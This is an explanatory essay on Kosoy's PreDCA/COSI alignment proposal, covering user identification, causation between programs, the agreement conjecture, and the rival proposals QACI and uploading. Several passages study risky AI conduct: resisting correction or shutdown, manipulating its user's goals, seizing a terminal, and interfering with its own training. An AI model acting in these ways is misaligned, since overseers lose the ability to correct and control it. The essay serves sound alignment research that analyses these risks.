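The test for precursors can fail in the most obvious case, where a hypothesis implies that the engineer builds the AI. To test whether she is a precursor, we suppose that she doesn't build it and discard every contribution that gives weight to her building it. This leaves only the contribution with no weight, which gives no information about whether G runs. This kind of supposition works for the AI's own actions because the AI has Knightian uncertainty about them, but a hypothesis may leave no such uncertainty about the engineer's actions. To fix this, Kosoy repeats the test on vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave the engineer's choice open.

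Kosoy had no concrete plan for the classifier. It might be based on a precursor's intelligence and computing power, along with a rough model of humans from neuroscience, which means that much of the work would fall outside the theory.

### Cause and effect between programs

The benign precursors of an AI include many people, most of whom are dead. Kosoy soon added a definition of causation between agents to single out the user among them. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, agents are programs, so one agent affects another if the first program's output determines whether the universe runs the second, or on what input.

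For example, suppose Alice raises a red or a green flag, and Bob sees it through his window and then stays in or goes out. Let A be Alice's program on her history, and let B(red) and B(green) be Bob's program on each of the two sights. Kosoy's test applies the bridge transform twice:

1. The first transform shows which computations the universe runs. If A outputs "red", what Bob does depends on the output of B(red), so the universe runs B(red). If A outputs "green", it runs B(green).
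2. We keep only the facts about Bob's computations and treat them as if they were the physical state.
3. The second transform shows which programs this new state depends on. Changing A's output from "red" to "green" changes which of Bob's computations runs, so Alice affects Bob.

To test the other direction, we keep the facts about Alice's computations and change the output of B(red). If she chose the flag before she could see what Bob would do, nothing about her changes, so Bob doesn't affect her choice. The test gets the direction of influence right without referring to time. The definition isn't quite finished, because there are two natural ways to restrict the facts to Bob's programs and Kosoy wasn't sure which is correct.

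We can also measure how strongly one agent affects another. Suppose Alice picks the colour by tossing a coin. If Bob always sees it correctly, his observation carries one bit of information about her action. If fog makes him mistake the colour one time in ten, his observation carries about 0.53 bits.

### Picking out the user

In 2023 Kosoy restated the proposal as Physicalist Superimitation. An ordinary imitator of a weak chess player would reproduce the player's blunders, whereas a superimitator would pursue the player's goal of winning and play much better. It might do better because it has more sensors and motors than the original, but Kosoy would find it disappointing if that were the only advantage, and would rather give it a faster computer to think with.

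The simplest 2023 version works roughly as follows under each hypothesis:

1. The AI finds the computations that the universe runs.
2. It finds the agents among them.
3. It picks out the user as the agent in a short causal loop with the AI during the AI's early history.
4. It infers the user's goal from the user's program.

It then combines the goals across hypotheses and chooses the policy that best achieves the result.

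The loop in the third step is the time it takes for the AI's output to affect an agent and for the agent's response to get back to the AI. Suppose the AI starts up in an office, connected to a screen, a keyboard and a camera:

| Agent | How the AI's output reaches it | Time until the AI sees a response |
|---|---|---|
| The woman at the keyboard | She reads the screen | 2 seconds |
| A colleague down the corridor | She tells him about it at lunch | 4 hours |
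| The director of the company | A monthly report | 3 weeks |
| The woman's great-grandmother | It never does | Never |

With a threshold of one minute, only the woman at the keyboard qualifies. The great-grandmother is a precursor of the AI, but the AI can't affect her. A second AI that the first builds next year can't become the user either, because it wasn't part of the loop at the start.

A fly that takes off whenever the text scrolls would complete the loop in less than a second. The AI should ignore a fly whose agency is below a threshold, so the designers have to set that threshold correctly and keep other agents out of the room. Kosoy compares a failure here to the film *The Fly*, in which a scientist tests a teleporter without noticing the insect in it with him.

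The AI discards any hypothesis that contains two candidates or none. This protects it from serving the wrong candidate, but if the fly did count as an agent, the AI would discard every accurate description of the office and have to choose among false ones.

The AI might also mistake information about a person for the person, as with the friend's note about the concert. In one reader's example, a computer searches a mathematical theory for a contradiction. If somebody were to get an electric shock whenever the search succeeded, the computer's output would always match whether that person screamed. Kosoy replied that a person produces many other outputs along the way, such as thoughts and movements, and the universe computes none of these when only the search takes place.

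### Why only the user's past counts

People's goals change, and an AI could change them deliberately. Suppose a user wants to end malaria in her district, and the AI has a 90% chance of achieving this. It could also persuade her, with a 100% chance of success, to want only a tidy desk, and then tidy it.

| Whose goal the AI pursues | Chance of success if it fights malaria | Chance of success if it changes the user |
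|---|---|---|
| The user's, whatever she comes to want | 0.9 | 1 |
| The user's before the AI influenced her | 0.9 | 0 |

In Kosoy's proposal, the AI infers its goal only from the user as she was before the AI began to influence her. That moment can be defined in terms of causation between programs. Changing her afterwards doesn't change the goal, so the AI has no reason to change her unless her earlier self would have approved.

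A record of the user's past would contain only the few thousand decisions she made. A program also determines what she would have done in every other situation, so the AI can use her whole policy. Several programs may fit equally well, and Kosoy would probably choose the simplest.

A critic worried that the proposal would lock in one person's outlook at one moment, including biases nobody had yet noticed. Kosoy doesn't regard lock-in as a meaningful concern. If a user wants people to keep debating what is good, that wish is already one of her values, and an AI with her goals would respect it. But this relies heavily on the AI inferring her values correctly. If it missed her wish to be able to reconsider, her later protests wouldn't correct it, because only her past self has authority over the AI.

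For the same reason, the AI wouldn't necessarily let anyone correct it or switch it off. Once it is confident that it has identified its precursors, it defers to them only as far as their inferred goals require. Kosoy listed this among the weaknesses of the 2022 version. Better tools for reading the AI's internal workings might reduce the danger. Kosoy has also suggested adding a rule against actions that could turn out catastrophic because the AI still knows too little. An error in identifying the user would otherwise be very hard to undo.

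### A definition of the target

PreDCA specifies what the AI should optimize but does not give an algorithm for doing so. Similarly, the rules of chess determine which move is best in any position but give no practical way to find it. Nobody could run the procedure as written, because it would require examining every program under every hypothesis about the universe.

Kosoy hopes that a feasible algorithm can approximate PreDCA. On a small scale, some learning algorithms already come close to the ideal Bayesian choice without tracking every hypothesis. The details are unknown, and Kosoy expects to be able to start on them only after much more work on the general theory of agents.

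Another reader pointed out that a realistic AI would use shortcuts to update its beliefs, and that something with its own goals might develop inside those shortcuts, where no test on hypotheses would find it. Kosoy replied that the AI would use an algorithm that provably, or at least conjecturally, converges to the correct hypothesis with high probability. Current deep learning methods may have guarantees of this kind that nobody has worked out. If these methods turned out to be unsuitable, researchers would have to modify them or invent new ones. This answer is consistent, but it makes the proposal's safety depend on an algorithm that doesn't exist yet.

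### Judging the AI by the user's own beliefs

Kosoy proposes that an AI is aligned with its user if its policy π approximately maximizes

$$E_{\Theta_{\text{usr}}}[\,U_{\text{usr}} \mid \pi\,],$$

where U_usr is the user's utility function and Θ_usr stands for her beliefs. It may seem strange to use her beliefs when the AI will know more than she does. But she is the one deciding whether to switch the AI on, and she can only judge that by what she believes now.

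Suppose exactly one of two treatments will cure a patient, and the user gives treatment A a 60% chance of being the right one. She could choose among three AIs:

| What the AI does | Chance of a cure, by the user's beliefs |
|---|---|
| Gives treatment A at once | 0.6 |
| Runs a reliable test, then gives the treatment it supports | 1 |
| Gives treatment B at once, because it started out certain that B works | 0.4 |

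The user's own beliefs imply that the best AI is the one that will end up better informed, so the criterion lets the AI learn things she doesn't know. But it rules out an AI that reaches different conclusions because it started from assumptions she would reject.

An AI can fail the criterion by having the wrong goal or the wrong beliefs. The definition of the user is meant to prevent the first failure, and it depends on the agency measure to identify her goal correctly. The malign simulations can cause the second. An AI with the right goal could still do terrible things if it came to believe that a simulator would otherwise punish the user.

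### The agreement conjecture

In the 2022 version, the classifier was supposed to remove such beliefs. Kosoy later concluded that the classifier might be unnecessary because of a conjecture, now called the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, that two physicalist agents in the same universe will come to similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence.

Cartesian agents don't have this property. Suppose Alice is very powerful and Bob isn't, and their priors over what "my sensors" will show are worded identically. "My sensors" still refers to Alice's sensors in her prior and Bob's in his, and simulators would have a reason to fake only Alice's readings. Alice might therefore give a high probability to being in a simulation, while Bob, who sits next to her and sees the same things, gives it almost none. In PreDCA, the AI is in Alice's position and its user is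 in Bob's.

If both are physicalist agents, the argument goes as follows:

1. Alice watches Bob closely, so a simulation that is to fool her has to include a convincing Bob.
2. A Bob who is convincing for long enough is a run of Bob's program.
3. For a physicalist agent, a run of its program on some input is an experience of its own, whatever computer the run takes place on. Bob should therefore expect to experience the simulation made for Alice.
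4. So Alice and Bob have about the same reason to think that they are in it.

The argument allows that the AI and the user could both wrongly believe the simulation hypothesis. Even then, every hypothesis the AI took seriously would contain the user in a short causal loop with the AI, so the AI would still be working for her and would believe only what she would believe on the same evidence.

The second step is the weak point, because simulators might need only a crude imitation of Bob that types plausible messages but isn't an agent. Kosoy considers this a real concern. But the imitation has to be good enough that the AI can't tell it from Bob, so perhaps anything that good is an agent with similar goals. If not, the agent detector could accept coarse imitations as possible users.

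Simulators might also try to get inside the loop by making tiny changes to what the AI sees that depend on its behavior from moment to moment. Kosoy answered that they would still have to compute how the AI and the user respond to each other, so they can't push the user out of the loop. A slight delay would leave the user under the threshold, so there would be two candidates and the AI would discard the hypothesis. The same reader objected that there are too many possible attacks for any procedure to filter out. Kosoy pointed to cryptography, where some protocols are secure against every attack their assumptions allow, although nobody could list those attacks.

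A proof might also have to assume that the two agents have similar goals. This would be circular for PreDCA, since the AI gets its goal from the user only if its beliefs about her are right. Kosoy acknowledges that the theorem could then be a useless tautology unless someone resolves the circularity.

### Whether people fit the conjecture

The conjecture covers the user only if she is a physicalist agent, and Kosoy regards it as open whether she is physicalist or Cartesian. How the AI models her also affects the goal it infers. Suppose the user mostly wants a pleasant life for herself. If the AI models her as a Cartesian agent, it will look for a goal defined on her actions and observations. If it models her as a physicalist, it may infer that she wants the universe to run her program on the inputs of a pleasant year. A computer simulation of her living that year would then satisfy the inferred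 goal by definition, even if the idea horrified her.

One reason to doubt that people are physicalists was their conflict with the monotonicity principle. The 2025 revision removed that reason, but others remain, such as the collector's wish for the original Vermeer.

Even if the user is a physicalist agent, her prior will differ from the AI's. Kosoy expects the difference to be comparable to that between using two different universal computers to measure simplicity. Evidence will remove the difference when mistakes are reversible, but some mistakes aren't. Suppose the user gives a 1% probability to the hypothesis that a new pesticide would permanently ruin the soil, which she counts as a loss of 1,000, and she expects a gain of 1 otherwise. If the hypothesis takes ten more bits to describe in the AI's language, the AI gives it a probability of only about 0.001%, and so would favor using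 a pesticide that the user would reject.

| | Probability of ruin | Expected gain from using the pesticide |
|---|---|---|
| User | 1% | −9.01 |
| AI | 0.001% | 0.99 |

The AI would spray the fields and the user wouldn't. Kosoy says that such differences matter, though perhaps not critically, and that the AI may have to rely more on the prior it infers for the user. Ten bits is a small difference between two languages, so the problem looks more serious than Kosoy suggests.

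The 2023 version assumes a single user and leaves groups for later. Groups are harder partly because different people's utilities have no common scale. Multiplying Bob's utilities by ten changes none of his choices, but it gives them ten times as much weight in a sum with Alice's. Any rule for combining utilities has to fix the scales, and the users may disagree about how. Kosoy has speculated that the AI might arrange cooperation among everyone who could have affected its creation.

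### Pointing to a file instead of a person

Tamsin Leake of the research group Orthogonal took two ideas from PreDCA for an alternative called QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval). They were to describe the universe from the outside and locate the user within it, and to rely on the user as she was before the AI existed. But Leake wanted a target that is easier to identify than an agent, because a search for agents might find a nearby fly or the process of evolution instead of the user.

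QACI depends on finding a file of several gigabytes of random data, which somebody generates on a computer before the AI is launched. A random string of that length almost certainly occurs nowhere else in the universe, so it can serve as a marker. The user reads the file and then writes an answer in a second file. The AI's goal refers to what the user would have written if the first file had contained a question instead.

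The question is fixed in advance, so the AI can't choose one that manipulates the user. It could be a request for an action that would save the world, for example. The user can pass her notes to another imagined interval, and from there to the next, until one of her imagined selves declares that she is done and provides a formula for scoring the AI's possible actions. The AI then outputs the action with the highest score.

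QACI avoids inferring a utility function from a program, because the user states what she wants after as much reflection as she likes. But it needs a precise definition of what it means to replace one file in a universe while leaving the rest alone, and the AI has to predict a long chain of hypothetical answers. It also depends on the user's judgement under odd conditions, since each interval is short and she has to continue work begun by versions of herself whose experiences she can't remember.

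Leake doubts that Kosoy's research will be ready in time, because it aims at a whole theory of intelligence. She also questions whether infra-Bayesianism is coherent, given its philosophical implications.

### Uploading

Cole Wyeth's *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) starts from the one clear case of an AI that would share a person's goals, a working copy of that person's brain on a computer. Wyeth suspects that there is essentially no other case, because an AI that learned enough about someone to serve them well would end up containing an emulation of them.

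Nobody can yet scan a brain in enough detail, so Wyeth proposes training a model to predict a person's actions using recordings from the person's brain. At first the recordings would be current, which makes prediction easy. Training would then use progressively older recordings, until the model had to reproduce the thinking that leads from the recording to the action. The model should be trained from scratch, because a large existing model might already be smarter than the person and have goals of its own.

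Superimitation and emulation both align one AI with one person, starting from that person's program. Superimitation extracts the person's goal and discards their mistakes. An emulation keeps both, and is better than the original mainly because it can run faster. It may also drift away from the original over the years, whereas superimitation uses the goal the person had at one point in the past.

In the discussion of the essay, Wyeth argued that a person's values may be about as complex as the person's whole mind, so that one has to run the mind to evaluate them. That would be a problem for Kosoy's agency measure, which subtracts the length of the goal. The smoker's policy took 1,000,000 bits to describe, and the simple goal of health scored 595,000. If his actual values take 990,000 bits to describe, they can't score more than 10,000. The measure would choose health, and an AI relying on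 it would neglect nearly everything else he cares about. Kosoy's measure depends on human goals being much simpler than human minds, and nobody has shown whether they are.

Readers of *Alignment as uploading with more steps* objected that a perfect copy of a cruel or power-hungry person would be dangerous. The objection applies equally to superimitation, which creates a more capable agent to pursue the user's goals, whatever they are. In response, Wyeth proposes uploading at least ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the others can restrain the few who turn out badly.

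### The debate in 2026

The proposal is now called Computational Superimitation, or COSI, to match the new name of the underlying theory. Kosoy's informal 2023 description is still the fullest. Kosoy and Appel work on the theory as the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy requested money to hire a third researcher, but raised none. The request described the proposal as "one candidate approach" and listed three current priorities: how learners exploit the structure of the world, how agents reason about their own thinking, and how several agents interact. All three belong to the general theory, and none is about identifying a user.

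Wyeth returned to the subject in 2026 in *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, which argues that nobody knows how to write down the relationship we want between a person and an AI. Specifying a particular human mathematically is close to impossible, and shortcuts can go wrong. For example, an AI designed to serve "the agent with access to this terminal" may seize the terminal and become the agent it serves. Wyeth concludes that an AI has to learn the relationship, but an AI competent enough to learn it may also be able to interfere with its training.

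COSI handles the example of the terminal because seizing it later doesn't change who was in the loop at the start or what she wanted at the time. Wyeth's other question, what we mean by "agent" when humans are not perfectly rational, is harder for Kosoy because the whole proposal depends on an agency measure that is still a toy model. One reader of *The hard core of alignment* suggested that we don't need formulas, since language models already understand phrases that refer to people. Another replied that further training for reward can change what those phrases mean to the model.

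Wyeth complains that very few people understand COSI's assumptions well enough to question them. Wyeth hopes that Kosoy and Appel won't decide on their own that they have specified alignment correctly and then build a superintelligence.

Kosoy answered on behalf of CORAL, while noting that Appel might see things differently. Kosoy does hope to build a superintelligence based on COSI or a successor to it, but only once four conditions hold:

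- The theory is far more developed than it is now.
- Theoretical work supports the assumptions. Researchers should reduce them to a simple core, study their consequences in detail and connect them with physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology.
- Experiments support them too, on small-scale models that researchers examine with interpretability tools derived from the theory.
- Waiting for stronger evidence is not feasible, because other projects are about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refuse to agree on a pause.

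These conditions are demanding, and the present theory is nowhere near meeting the standard of evidence set by the second and third. They also fit what Kosoy wrote in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, that if a project builds such an AI alone, the only thing its builders absolutely must know in advance is that the AI is aligned, and that they should commit to never making anyone regret having supported the project or not having opposed it. Kosoy also believes that aligning a full superintelligence may be easier than aligning one restricted to a few narrow tasks, though many researchers assume the opposite.

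CORAL itself would judge whether the conditions hold. Kosoy invites criticism from other researchers and supports a worldwide moratorium that would also bind CORAL. Without a moratorium, Kosoy doesn't promise to wait for a global academic consensus, which Kosoy expects will never come.
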